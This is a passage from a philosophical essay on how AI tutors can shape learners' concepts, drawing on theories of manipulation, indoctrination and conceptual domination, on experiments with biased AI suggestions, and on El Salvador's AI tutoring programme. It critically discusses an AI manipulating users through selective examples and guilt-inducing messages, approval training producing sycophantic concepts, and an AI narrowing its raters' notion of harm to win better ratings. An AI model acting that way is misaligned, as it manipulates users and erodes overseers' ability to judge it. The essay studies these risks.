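| Hidden influence | Yes, if Ruth could not easily have found the gap | Yes, on the same condition | Perhaps, if influence can be hidden without anyone hiding it |
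| Trickery by the influencer's standards | Yes | No | No |
| Trickery by an objective standard | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because nobody was trying to influence her |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | No, if the developer took care to show her good reasons | Yes |

Ruth reads the same twelve stories in each case, so she could not tell from them which case she was in. Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, thinks influences only resemble clear cases of it to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. In Ruth's case, that feature is the selection of stories, and someone who knew what the chatbot had left out could reasonably object to that selection.

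The developer might answer that every teacher has to select examples. Defenders of nudges, subtle influences meant to improve people's choices without coercion, similarly argue that any way of presenting a choice will favour some option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, a teacher has to select examples but can still be at fault for which ones they select.

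### Accounts of indoctrination

Philosophers of education have a parallel debate about indoctrination. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, divides the main theories by whether they focus on the content, method or outcome of teaching.

A popular content theory defines indoctrination as teaching an ideology, a set of values and rigid beliefs about how the world is or should be. One objection is that ordinary civics lessons would then count as indoctrination, because they promote democracy. The theory is also hard to apply to concepts, because a student can learn from a historian what revolutionaries meant by a "class enemy" without accepting any of their ideology. The concept of gaslighting is not an ideology, so Ruth's lesson is not indoctrination under this theory.

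According to a method theory, teachers indoctrinate when they get students to believe things without enabling them to evaluate those beliefs rationally. But Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena point out that blatant indoctrinators often teach arguments for their doctrine and standard rebuttals of its critics. If the chatbot gave Ruth ready answers to anyone who questioned her use of the word, she would have more arguments but might be no better at evaluating the concept.

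The teacher's intention might also distinguish teaching from manipulation. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes attempts to diagnose indoctrination either from teachers' intentions and methods or from their results. *Another Look at Indoctrination* argues that an intention to indoctrinate is not necessary, and that the debate has neglected the learner's experience. AI tutors strengthen the case that intention is not necessary. If training on approval produced the twelve stories, no one may have intended Ruth to learn the wide concept, but her concept is just as skewed as if someone had.

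Finally, an outcome theory says that teaching indoctrinates if it makes people dogmatic, so that they ignore or dismiss relevant challenges. This closely matches the third condition of ownership, that the learner can still revise or drop the concept. But Ruth might finish the twelve stories with an open mind and change her concept as soon as a friend described an honest disagreement. Under this theory, the lesson would then not count as indoctrination, even though it had misled her. Ranalli also notes that some dogmatism seems harmless, as when students learn that the Earth is round and never hear what flat-earthers say.

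### Why concepts are harder to judge than beliefs

Theories of indoctrination mostly concern beliefs. Wareham (2024), in *Non-cognitive religious influence and initiation*, criticises John Tillson's theory of religious upbringing for this focus. Tillson recognises that influence can also form concepts, abilities and attitudes. But according to Wareham, he treats improper religious influence largely as instilling certain propositions, and so misses harms to the child's autonomy. She prefers Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people decide for themselves what makes a life valuable and live accordingly. This requires that they would endorse their attitudes on reflection, and that nothing has undermined this reflection without their knowledge.

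If the chatbot had told Ruth that her boyfriend lied about last Tuesday, she could have checked. The twelve stories contain no false statement to check, and she would have to compare all of them to see what they leave out. She also never decides to accept the concept. She could withhold judgment about a claim, but after she reads the stories, a quarrel the next evening simply looks like gaslighting to her. She can't always ask for the reasons in advance either, because people can understand some reasons for using a concept only after they have learned it.

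Ludwig Wittgenstein stressed how much teaching works without giving reasons. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a child's first language lessons as training rather than explanation. Adults point at things and name them, the child copies them, and the adults correct any mistakes. Wittgenstein says he would also use examples and practice to teach someone who lacked a concept such as "regular" or "the same", and that in doing so he would be telling the learner no less than he knows himself.

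A rule that teachers may teach only by giving reasons would therefore condemn ordinary schooling. Ranalli calls this the "paradox of indoctrination". Education aims to produce people who hold their beliefs rationally, but students must first accept some principles of reasoning that they cannot or should not evaluate.

Wittgenstein also showed why training by example can go wrong. He imagines a pupil who learns to add two repeatedly and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012 and thinks he is carrying on in the same way. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so a good teacher gives the pupil further cases and corrects his mistakes. Ruth's chatbot stopped after twelve stories that fit both the narrow and the wide concept of gaslighting.

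Unlike a small child, Ruth already knows what lying, forgetting and self-doubt are. The chatbot could have explained gaslighting to her in those terms, so training was not the only way to teach her the concept. A tutor would have a better reason to rely on training if nobody could yet put the concept into words. The four grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas from examples without explanations, but they had agreed to the lessons and could test the moves on a board.

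### Improving someone's concepts without asking

A tutor might shape a learner's concepts for the learner's own good. Kitsik argues in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering* that people can reasonably object even then. Conceptual engineering is the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts, and Kitsik focuses on its use to change what people infer and notice. For example, getting rid of the ethnic slur "boche" might make people less likely to infer from someone being German that they are cruel. Sally Haslanger's proposal to redefine "man" and "woman" partly in terms of social advantage and disadvantage might make gender inequality more noticeable.

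Kitsik starts from a broad definition of epistemic paternalism, which is interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they know or believe. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury that would give them too much weight. But so does anyone who rounds off the time for a stranger, which is obviously harmless. She therefore picks out a narrower practice, "paternalistic cognitive engineering", which has the following features:

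- The engineer deliberately shapes how people form beliefs, relying on assumptions about how their minds work.
- The engineer does not consult them.
- The aim is to improve their thinking, including what they pay attention to.
- They could reasonably regard this as violating their sovereignty over their own minds.

Kitsik assumes that such an objection is reasonable if the engineer exercises significant control and could have openly persuaded, informed or educated people instead, even if that took more resources or worked less well. One of her examples is a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation, so says that 99 percent of patients survive rather than that 1 percent die. Neil Levy has argued that such framing doesn't bypass reason, because it implicitly recommends the operation and a doctor's recommendation is a good reason to have it. Kitsik replies that the patient can still object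 to how much control the doctor exercised, because the doctor could have stated the recommendation openly and explained it.

Now suppose a charity runs Ruth's chatbot and chose the twelve stories because people are often slow to recognise that their partners are abusive. Even if the charity is right about her boyfriend, Ruth would have a complaint, because it could have told her its worry and let her judge. Kitsik counts such a complaint as a reason against the practice, but one that other reasons can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. According to the entry, it is plausible that Irving does the right thing on balance, but that helping her some other way would have been better.

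Kitsik considers several defences of reshaping people's concepts without consulting them. One is that if well-meaning engineers hold back, chance or malicious people will shape those concepts instead. She answers that engineers have another option, which is to teach people how concepts steer their thinking and then offer suggestions with reasons. Another defence is that many people would rather not be bothered with the reasons. Kitsik compares reshaping concepts on that basis to hugging strangers without asking. Many people might like it, but some would see it as a violation, so it may be better to ask or refrain.

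She is more sympathetic to arguments based on the effects on other people. She thinks a campaign against using "rape" as a metaphor in sport is plausibly justified, even if it relies partly on social pressure, because the metaphors encourage false and harmful beliefs about victims and arguments alone change few minds. She is less convinced by an imagined campaign to impose Haslanger's definitions through institutions, since people can more reasonably disagree about which aspects of gender deserve attention. The general tendency of people's knowledge to benefit society is not enough, since it could also be used to justify secretly playing lectures on quantum mechanics to a sleeping person.

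Conceptual engineers who want to change a whole society's concepts can't explain themselves to everyone. A chatbot is already talking to each of its users, so its developer has much less excuse for not consulting them. But consultation may not be enough. People have limited conscious control over their concepts and may keep thinking with an old one after agreeing to revise it, as Edouard Machery and Eugen Fischer, both cited by Kitsik, point out. If Ruth found out about the missing stories and rejected the wide concept, she might still react to every denial as she did before.

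Kitsik's argument covers only deliberate shaping that aims to help. It does not apply if training on approval favoured the stories without anyone deciding that it should, or if the developer wanted to profit from Ruth. The second case would be closer to what Matthew Shields calls conceptual domination.

### Experiments on influence that people do not notice

Experiments could test whether people would notice an influence like this, but the closest existing ones measured attitudes and perceptual judgments rather than concepts. Someone can change their mind about the death penalty, or see a face as slightly sadder, without learning a new way to categorize things.

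In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

In *Science Advances*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote short essays about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key. Each suggestion was about 24 words long and favoured testing. A third group read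 a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the views of people who saw the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions again moved people towards the AI's side, while the control group's opinions did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social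 issues*.

The suggestions contained reasons. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued the sentence by saying the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Such reasons may have persuaded people, but those who read the arguments as a list changed their views less, which suggests that the arguments do not explain the whole effect.

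The failed warnings are also a problem for one version of the hidden-influence account. Alan Strudler holds that an influence is manipulative if it works only because people are unaware of how it works. But the people who knew about the bias in advance shifted as much as the others, so ignorance of the bias can't explain why the suggestions worked. They may still have been unaware of how the suggestions were affecting them as they wrote.

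The experiments measured only short-term effects and did not identify the cause. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with AI suggestions shift from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. If Ruth drafted a message to a friend this way, she might spend her time considering the chatbot's description of a quarrel and never come up with her own.

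Two further studies come closer to concepts because they looked at how people sort things. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and diagnosed the disease according to which colour was more common. An AI labelled most of the pictures correctly but was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. In the first experiment, with 169 participants, people who had the AI's advice got an average of 2.21 of the ten pictures of this type wrong, compared with 0.69 for people without it.

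The second experiment, with 199 participants, then removed the AI. People who had used it still misclassified 18 percent of the misleading pictures, compared with 5 percent in the other group. Both groups also sorted five new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and on which the AI had never given advice. People who had used the AI sorted an average of 2.91 of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 in the other group. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a shift in the boundary of a concept. But the participants had learned the correct rule from the instructions, and the unaided phase followed the aided one. Vicente and Matute say that people may have learned a new criterion from the AI, or may just have needed time to start paying attention again.

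Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. Vicente and Matute's third experiment, with 197 participants, suggests that this may not protect him much. One group first sorted the pictures alone and got 7 percent of the misleading ones wrong. When they then sorted with the AI's help, their error rate rose to 37 percent. About four-fifths of all participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

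*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. The first participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, although the correct figure was 50. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias, answering "more sad" 65 percent of the time. New participants then judged each group themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9 percent before they saw any of the AI's answers to an average of 56.3 percent while they were seeing them, and reached 61.4 percent by the end. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

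By contrast, working with an accurate algorithm made Glickman and Sharot's participants better at estimating what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced them just as strongly, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more. So people can pick up an AI's skill through the same process that gives them its bias. This process resembles Wittgenstein's training, and whether it helps depends largely on the examples.

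Another experiment by Glickman and Sharot comes closest to the twelve stories. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures. They chose a white man about 32 percent of the time beforehand and significantly more often afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. The pictures contained no argument or false statement. They probably changed the participants' idea of a typical financial manager, since the participants presumably still agreed about what the job was. A trial comparing learning about gaslighting from a chatbot and from a leaflet could look for a similar effect on concepts if it also varied which examples people saw.

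### Teaching by asking questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes that AI systems should ask questions as a philosopher does instead of nudging people. He thinks people increasingly need AI to cope with complicated decisions, and that refusing its help could leave them unable to pursue their goals effectively. But if AI frames all those decisions, people risk "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities come less and less from themselves.

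To show how questions avoid this, Koralus uses a standard example from introductory philosophy. Someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks them about a person who looks at a broken watch at noon, when it happens to show twelve o'clock. Most people say this person doesn't know the time, and they tend to reconsider their definition of knowledge. They use their own judgment to change their mind, even though someone else asked the question.

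Koralus calls the goal of this process erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever questions they considered from an appropriate range. They don't have to work through every question, but they do have to respond to those that arise. If a question helps them towards equilibrium, the resulting view is their own, even if a machine asked the question. Koralus's ideal is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the central questions about a topic but doesn't try to convert them. The students may never find out what the tutor thinks, and may end up disagreeing.

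The chatbot could still mislead Ruth by asking questions. It might begin with "When did you first stop trusting your memory?", which assumes that she has stopped. It could also ask only fair questions but avoid asking whether her boyfriend might honestly remember things differently. Koralus acknowledges that putting something as a question gives it no special status, and that a sophist can look like a philosopher. In a lecture for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he adds that no fixed sequence of questions distinguishes the two, and that the difference depends on the aim of the conversation. An AI that supports people's search for the truth must therefore also be seeking the truth.

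This is probably correct, but it means that Ruth cannot rule out manipulation just by reading the chatbot's questions, because two tutors with different aims could ask her exactly the same ones. Over a longer conversation, though, their questions should differ. A tutor that aimed at a stable judgment would eventually raise the question most likely to overturn hers, while a tutor that was steering her would avoid that question. Ruth could notice the omission only if she had thought of the question herself or heard it from someone else.

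Equilibrium is also a weaker safeguard for concepts than for beliefs, because concepts influence which questions people think to ask. If Ruth has learned to ask only whether her boyfriend denied something, she may never think of a question that would change her verdict. Koralus would have the AI draw its questions from communities of people who have thought about the subject. That would help with gaslighting, since therapists and others could supply plenty of questions, but not with a concept that only a machine had.

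### Signs of a fair lesson

Ruth cannot observe the aims of the AI or its developer, but she can examine the lesson. Kitsik describes a "consultative" alternative to paternalistic engineering. The engineer suggests a revised concept, explains its aims and how it is supposed to work, and leaves people free to refuse it. A lesson like this would have several features that Ruth could see.

It would present rival concepts. Besides gaslighting, the chatbot could describe ordinary lying, defensiveness, and couples who honestly remember things differently, and show how each would apply to Ruth's quarrels. It should describe each rival in a way that people who use that concept would accept. Callan and Arena's point about indoctrinators applies here, since a tutor can mention an alternative only to give the learner a rebuttal to it.

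The chatbot would also invite counterexamples. It could ask Ruth to think of a denial that is not gaslighting, or provide one if she gets stuck. This would fix the problem with the twelve stories, because a single honest disagreement separates the wide concept from the narrow one. The chatbot's responses to her objections also help distinguish teaching from manipulation. It might explain why her example does or doesn't count, or revise what it said earlier. If it instead tells her that doubting the concept is typical of victims, it is pressuring her.

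Before the lesson, the tutor would explain why it was introducing the concept and how it had chosen the examples. The charity could say that it wants to help people recognise abuse and has started with clear cases. Disclosure lets Ruth decide whether to continue, which answers much of Kitsik's complaint. But the autocomplete experiments suggest that disclosure may not protect her from a skewed set of examples, so the lesson would still need rival concepts and counterexamples.

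Finally, Ruth should be able to refuse the concept without penalty. If she tells the tutor she would rather not call her boyfriend's behaviour gaslighting, a fair tutor will keep helping her without using the word, perhaps by noting that he denied sending a message that is still on her phone. An unfair one might keep returning to the word, become less helpful, or treat her refusal as a symptom. Ruth can test this at any point by declining to use the word and seeing how the chatbot responds.

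## Finding out whose purposes the concept serves

A lesson can have all of these features and still teach a concept that suits somebody other than the learner. In 2017, two members of the US Congress sponsored the Anti-Pyramid Promotional Scheme Act, a bill that lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies had helped to write. These companies sell through distributors, who earn money from their own sales and from recruiting more distributors. American courts had treated such a company as a pyramid scheme if nobody outside it bought the products, because most members would then lose money once recruitment stopped. The bill defined a pyramid scheme as a plan that pays people for recruiting rather than for sales to "ultimate users", but it counted the distributors themselves as ultimate users, so a company with no outside customers could fall outside the definition.

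Someone who learned this definition from a chatbot could apply it correctly to new companies, explain it and reason with it. She might still lose her savings to a company that the definition excluded. Knowing who wanted the definition and why would help her find out what was wrong with it.

### Conceptual domination

Shields (2021), in *Conceptual Domination*, uses the bill to criticise an assumption he finds throughout the literature on conceptual engineering. Philosophers tend to suppose that people who argue over a definition are trying to find the correct or best one. Shields thinks that many of them are not. He says that people engage in conceptual domination when they meet the following conditions:

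- They aim to get a view of a concept widely adopted and enforced.
- They do so by exploiting institutions or the authority that institutions give them.
- They do so because the view serves interests of theirs, usually material ones, that are irrelevant to inquiry about the concept or interfere with it.

He takes the word "domination" from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who applied it to institutions that deny people a say in the conditions under which they act. Conceptual domination means denying a say to people who are entitled to one. Cell biologists may exclude laypeople from a debate about how to define cell death, but all voters are entitled to a say in a referendum on who can marry.

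Honest and self-interested advocacy of a definition can look the same from outside. Shields imagines a scholar who concludes, after careful thought, that spending money is a form of speech, and a lobbyist who drafts a law defining it that way because it would benefit corporations. Both defend the same definition, but only the scholar would give it up if someone showed that it was mistaken. Shields maintains this distinction even when the scholar's view is repugnant, because being badly wrong is not a form of domination.

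Because motives are hard to see, he suggests four signs to look for. One is strikingly poor reasoning. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that the definition excluded waterboarding, and they didn't mention a case in which a court had upheld the convictions of law officers for waterboarding prisoners. Dominators may also use their authority to settle the question, avoid defending their view to experts, or hide what they stand to gain. Representative Marsha Blackburn, for example, wrote an article supporting the pyramid-scheme bill but didn't mention the industry's donations to her. None of these signs is conclusive. Sincere people often reason badly, and a clever dominator may consult widely, like a manager who listens to the staff at every meeting but never acts on what they say.

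Shields's longest example is the concept of a conspiracy theory. M. Giulia Napolitano and Kevin Reuter have proposed defining the term so that every conspiracy theory has certain faults as an explanation. In *Conceptual Engineering, Conceptual Domination, and the Case of Conspiracy Theories*, Shields (2023) objects that people in powerful institutions already use the label to dismiss their critics, including critics who have not alleged a conspiracy. David Coady, whom he cites, compares the label to "heresy". Ginna Husting and Martin Orr reached a similar conclusion in two studies of *New York Times* articles. Shields adds that researchers who measure belief in conspiracy theories usually ask about the 9/11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy or the death of Princess Diana. They seldom ask about the Bush administration's false claim that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, though that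 claim had the same faults and helped to justify a war.

Shields thinks Napolitano and Reuter are sincere, and he doesn't accuse them of domination. But he worries that a better definition would lend respectability to a label that others use to silence people, and thinks it may be wiser to abandon the negative concept. His evidence of selective use is good, but it is weaker as evidence of motive, because researchers may be copying one another's questionnaires. The evidence also allows a less drastic remedy, which is to keep the negative concept and apply it to governments too.

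Shields says that people can engage in conceptual domination without intending to, because they often misjudge their own motives. Even so, his account may not cover every AI tutor, because a lobbyist who deceives himself still has a motive, while a training process that happens to favour one definition does not. Shields also allows that a concept can do harm without domination. If researchers devised a concept of conspiracy theory to fight misinformation, and officials then used it to silence dissent, the researchers would not be dominators. A learner therefore can't tell whether a concept harms her from its maker's motives alone.

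### Authority to change other people's concepts

Even a developer with good motives may lack the authority to change everyone's concepts. In *The New Philosopher-Kings*, Smyth argues that conceptual engineers need authority over the people whose concepts they revise, and that good consequences do not give them that authority. Concepts are parts of people's minds, he says, and some, such as "gay" or "Black", are also parts of their identities. He requires that the engineer be able to explain truthfully how the change, and the means of bringing it about, connect to strong practical reasons that the concept's users themselves have.

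It is enough that most users could be shown such reasons if they were reflective and well informed; they don't have to agree. Smyth thinks that extending the concept of marriage to same-sex couples passes this test, because much of the opposition rested on disgust or on the false belief that people choose to be gay. He thinks that Haslanger's proposal to define racial groups by their social subordination or privilege fails it. Many Black people associate being Black with joy, pride and a shared culture as well as with oppression, and Smyth sees no prejudice or factual mistake that would justify discounting their reasons.

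The charity from the previous section could probably meet the condition if it taught Ruth the narrow concept of gaslighting. It could truthfully tell her that she wants to know whether she can trust her memory and that the concept will help her find out. A developer that taught her the wide concept to keep her coming back could not truthfully give her that kind of explanation.

Smyth exempts people who only add a concept. When the philosopher Kate Manne coined "himpathy" for excessive sympathy with powerful men, she didn't need anyone's permission, because she wasn't altering a concept that people already used. The exemption seems to cover an AI tutor that coins a word for a machine concept. Ruth's case is less clear, because the chatbot adds a concept to her mind but also revises a public word if it teaches the wide version to millions of people. Smyth notes that if concepts get their meaning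 from their relations to one another, it may be impossible to add one without changing others.

Smyth's condition also relies on someone to judge what better-informed people would have reason to accept. A developer might dismiss every objector as misinformed. Smyth guards against this by asking for an account of the objector's bias or mistake, like the one he gives for opposition to same-sex marriage. But an AI tutor can supply the reasons as well as the concept. If a chatbot first persuaded Ruth that a good partner never contradicts her, the wide concept would then serve her reasons. The reasons that count should therefore include ones she had before the lessons began.

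### How a tutor's concepts come to suit someone else

Training on approval may have produced Ruth's twelve stories. It could also widen the concept of gaslighting with each version of the model, if users would rather hear that a partner was at fault than that they may have been wrong themselves. The company would then have more satisfied customers. This worry has some basis, because users approve of replies that weaken their own judgment, but nobody has traced the history of a particular concept this way.

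A company can also write the concept into its assistant's rules. For example, a rule might require the assistant to explain addiction as dependence on a substance. A user who learned this definition would conclude that nobody can be addicted to a chatbot. The rule would help the company just as the phrase "ultimate user" helped the marketing industry, even if the rule's author only wanted to stop the assistant from making medical diagnoses.

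When a government buys an AI tutor, its curriculum determines much of what the tutor teaches. Governments have long chosen concepts for schoolchildren, such as "citizen", "martyr" or "founding father". A tutor that answers questions lets governments influence what students hear in conversation as well as what they read in textbooks.

Sometimes nobody intends the bias. If Husting and Orr are right about how newspapers use the phrase "conspiracy theory", a model that learned it from newspapers would probably apply it more readily to outsiders' accusations than to false accusations by officials. Governments would benefit without having done anything, and the developer might not know about the bias. The autocomplete experiments showed that a biased assistant can change people's opinions, but the researchers had introduced that bias on purpose.

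An AI may also gain when people judge it in terms that it taught them. If it narrows its judges' concept of a harmful answer, it will get better verdicts without behaving any better. The "human simulator" that worried Christiano and colleagues tells overseers what they already believe, whereas this AI would change what they count as a good answer. The AI wouldn't need to plan this. If the same people learn from a model and rate it, as Ruth does when she gives her tutor a thumbs-up, training will reward whatever teaching makes them more lenient.

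An investigator would look for different evidence in each case:

| Route | Does someone have to intend it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | No | Ratings data, and changes in how successive versions of the model use the word |
| Company rules | Someone writes the rule, perhaps for another purpose | The rules, and the instructions that the model receives |
| State curriculum | Usually | Contracts, curriculum documents, and what the same model teaches elsewhere |
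| Bias in the training text | No | Whether the model uses the word consistently in similar cases about different people |
| Judges who learned from the AI | No | Whether they judge it more leniently than people who learned elsewhere |

### A constructed example: manipulation without intentions

In an invented case, Ana has just joined a consumer agency, where she will handle complaints about chatbots. She thinks of manipulation roughly as influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgment. To prepare, she asks an AI tutor for a more precise definition. The tutor says that manipulation requires an intention to deceive, and that AI systems have no intentions, so they can never manipulate anyone.

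Ana's agency then receives several complaints:

| Complaint | Ana's verdict before the lesson | Her verdict after it |
|---|---|---|
| A salesman invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| A fundraiser makes a widow feel guilty, using only true statements, until she donates | Manipulation | Not manipulation, because he did not deceive her |
| A companion chatbot says it will be lonely when a user tries to log off, because training rewarded long conversations | Manipulation | Not manipulation, because the chatbot has no intentions |
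| The chatbot's developer discovers this habit and keeps it because it is profitable | Manipulation | Manipulation only if the developer meant to deceive users |

Ana's agency will also record no cases of manipulation by AI systems, however they behave, and she can close such complaints without reading the conversations. A law against manipulative AI systems would not forbid anything a system did. Ana can still say that the companion's message was false or that it harmed a lonely person. But if the agency may act only on manipulation, it can't help the user on either of those grounds.

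Noggle's early account, like the tutor's definition, makes manipulation depend on the influencer's state of mind, so the definition isn't absurd. But most philosophers who discuss pressure count it as manipulation, and the tutor left those cases out. Its claim that AI systems have no intentions is also controversial. The exemption depends on both the definition and this claim, because someone who accepted the definition but thought that some systems do have intentions would have to investigate each complaint.

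Ana can look for signs that the definition was designed to exempt AI models. She could ask whether a company can manipulate its customers when no single employee meant to deceive them. If the tutor says yes and explains that a company's policies are enough, she can ask why a model's training isn't. She should also check whether the tutor mentioned that it is one of the models the definition exempts. Disclosing this would not make the definition correct, but Ana would have known to ask which cases the definition excludes.

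### AI tutors in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced an agreement to bring its chatbot Grok to pupils across El Salvador. The company promised to reach more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years (xAI, 2025). The tutoring would follow the curriculum and adapt to each pupil's pace and preferences, and xAI would develop the system with the government.

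El Salvador was already trying out AI tutors. The Salvadoran broadcaster Canal 12 traces the programme to a pilot in ten schools in 2024. Caracol Radio's *Presidente salvadoreño destaca evaluación de plan piloto con IA en escuelas públicas* (2026) reports that President Nayib Bukele said in September 2026 that the pilot had been running in 171 public schools for a little over a year. He said it had since expanded to more than 1,000 schools and would reach all public schools within 18 months. In October, Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) also put the number at 1,000 schools and gave a target of about 500,000 pupils.

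News outlets disagree about which tutor the pilot schools used. San Marino RTV describes the 171 schools as a trial of Grok, and Infobae's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) traces the tutoring programme to the agreement with xAI. But if the pilot was a little over a year old in September 2026, it began several months before that agreement. The World Bank, which supports the reform, has described the reform's digital systems as locally developed. The bank's president visited a school in Santa Tecla that uses a system called the Learning Experience Platform, according to Infobae's *Nayib Bukele se reúne con presidente del Banco Mundial* (2026).

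El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners in developing the tools. The most likely explanation is that the pilot began with other software and Grok joined later. Canal 12's account is clearer because it mentions the pilot and the Grok agreement separately. It is unclear whether any of the pilot pupils had used Grok by the time they were evaluated in June 2026, so their results are not evidence about Grok.

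Those results were good. El Salvador in English reports that 1,198 pupils took PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test, and did about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the averages for Germany and Sweden. Bukele himself warned against giving AI all the credit, because the reform also included teacher training and other support. The World Bank cautioned that the results do not represent the whole school system. Its caution is more creditable because it is lending US$501 million for the reform (World Bank, 2026) and so has some interest in its success. In any case, test scores cannot show whose purposes a tutor's concepts serve, because a pupil can become excellent at fractions while learning a slanted concept of citizenship.

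The government has considerable power over those concepts because it sets the curriculum, helps to develop the tutor and decides which schools get it. Ruth can switch to another chatbot, but a pupil can't easily leave a tutor that the school has adopted. The government has also regulated words directly. Infobae lists a ban on inclusive language in schools among Bukele's education reforms. Inclusive Spanish includes forms such as "todes", meaning "everyone", which some speakers use to avoid the masculine "todos". Without these forms, pupils can still learn to think about people who are neither men nor women, but they lose one ordinary occasion for learning the concept. A ministry that made the forms compulsory would be using the same power.

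None of the outlets reports that xAI or the government has used this power to slant a lesson, or that officials told a tutor to follow the language ban. An investigator could check by asking for the tutor's instructions and putting the same questions to the school and public versions of the model. If the two explained "censorship" differently, that would be worth pursuing, though the school version might just be simplifying the explanation for children. According to Infobae, the agreement provides for regular audits. These would help if the auditors examined how the tutor explains such words, as well as how it protects pupils' data, and published what they found.

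### What developers say about independent thinking

One can also look for a developer's purposes in the rules it publishes for how its models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both address users' independence, in different ways.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as forms of steering. Ruth's twelve stories would break this rule if an agenda lay behind them, but perhaps not if training on approval had favoured them by accident. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names human agency as one of them but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. That is sensible for an assistant that carries out tasks, but it gives a tutor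 less guidance, because what Ruth intends after the lesson depends partly on the concepts she learns in it.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 covers how people form their views in more detail. Under it, Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, offer balanced perspectives, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude should also not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Ana's tutor would be teaching a narrower concept of manipulation than this one. Under the constitution, Claude may weigh harms that its conduct could cause Anthropic, but it should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people.

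In these documents the companies describe what they want, and training may not achieve it. They are also defining the good conduct by which people will judge their own products, which puts them in something like the marketing lobby's position. The important difference is that anyone can read the documents and quote them against a model that behaves otherwise. A learner who caught her tutor breaking its developer's published rule would know that something had gone wrong, but she would still have to find out whether training had failed or the company had not meant what it wrote.

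### Whether a promoter's interest counts against a concept

Someone might object that this commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin instead of its merits. The scholar and the lobbyist defended the same definition of speech, and whether it is a good definition doesn't depend on which of them uses it. The women who developed the concept of sexual harassment also had a strong interest in its adoption, since they wanted the harassment to stop, while their employers often stood to benefit if no such concept existed. If having an interest in a concept were enough to discredit it, hardly any important concept would survive.

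The objection is right that the tutor's interest doesn't settle the verdict. But a learner seldom starts with a full view of a concept's merits. Often her main reason for accepting it is that a knowledgeable tutor taught it to her, and the tutor's interest affects how good a reason that is. Suppose Ana thinks a definition is as likely as not to be the best available. A disinterested expert would teach it 80 percent of the time if it were the best and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. When this expert teaches it, the odds that it is the best rise from even to 4 to 1. If an interested tutor would teach it in either case, the odds stay even, so the tutor's teaching it gives Ana no reason to accept or reject it.

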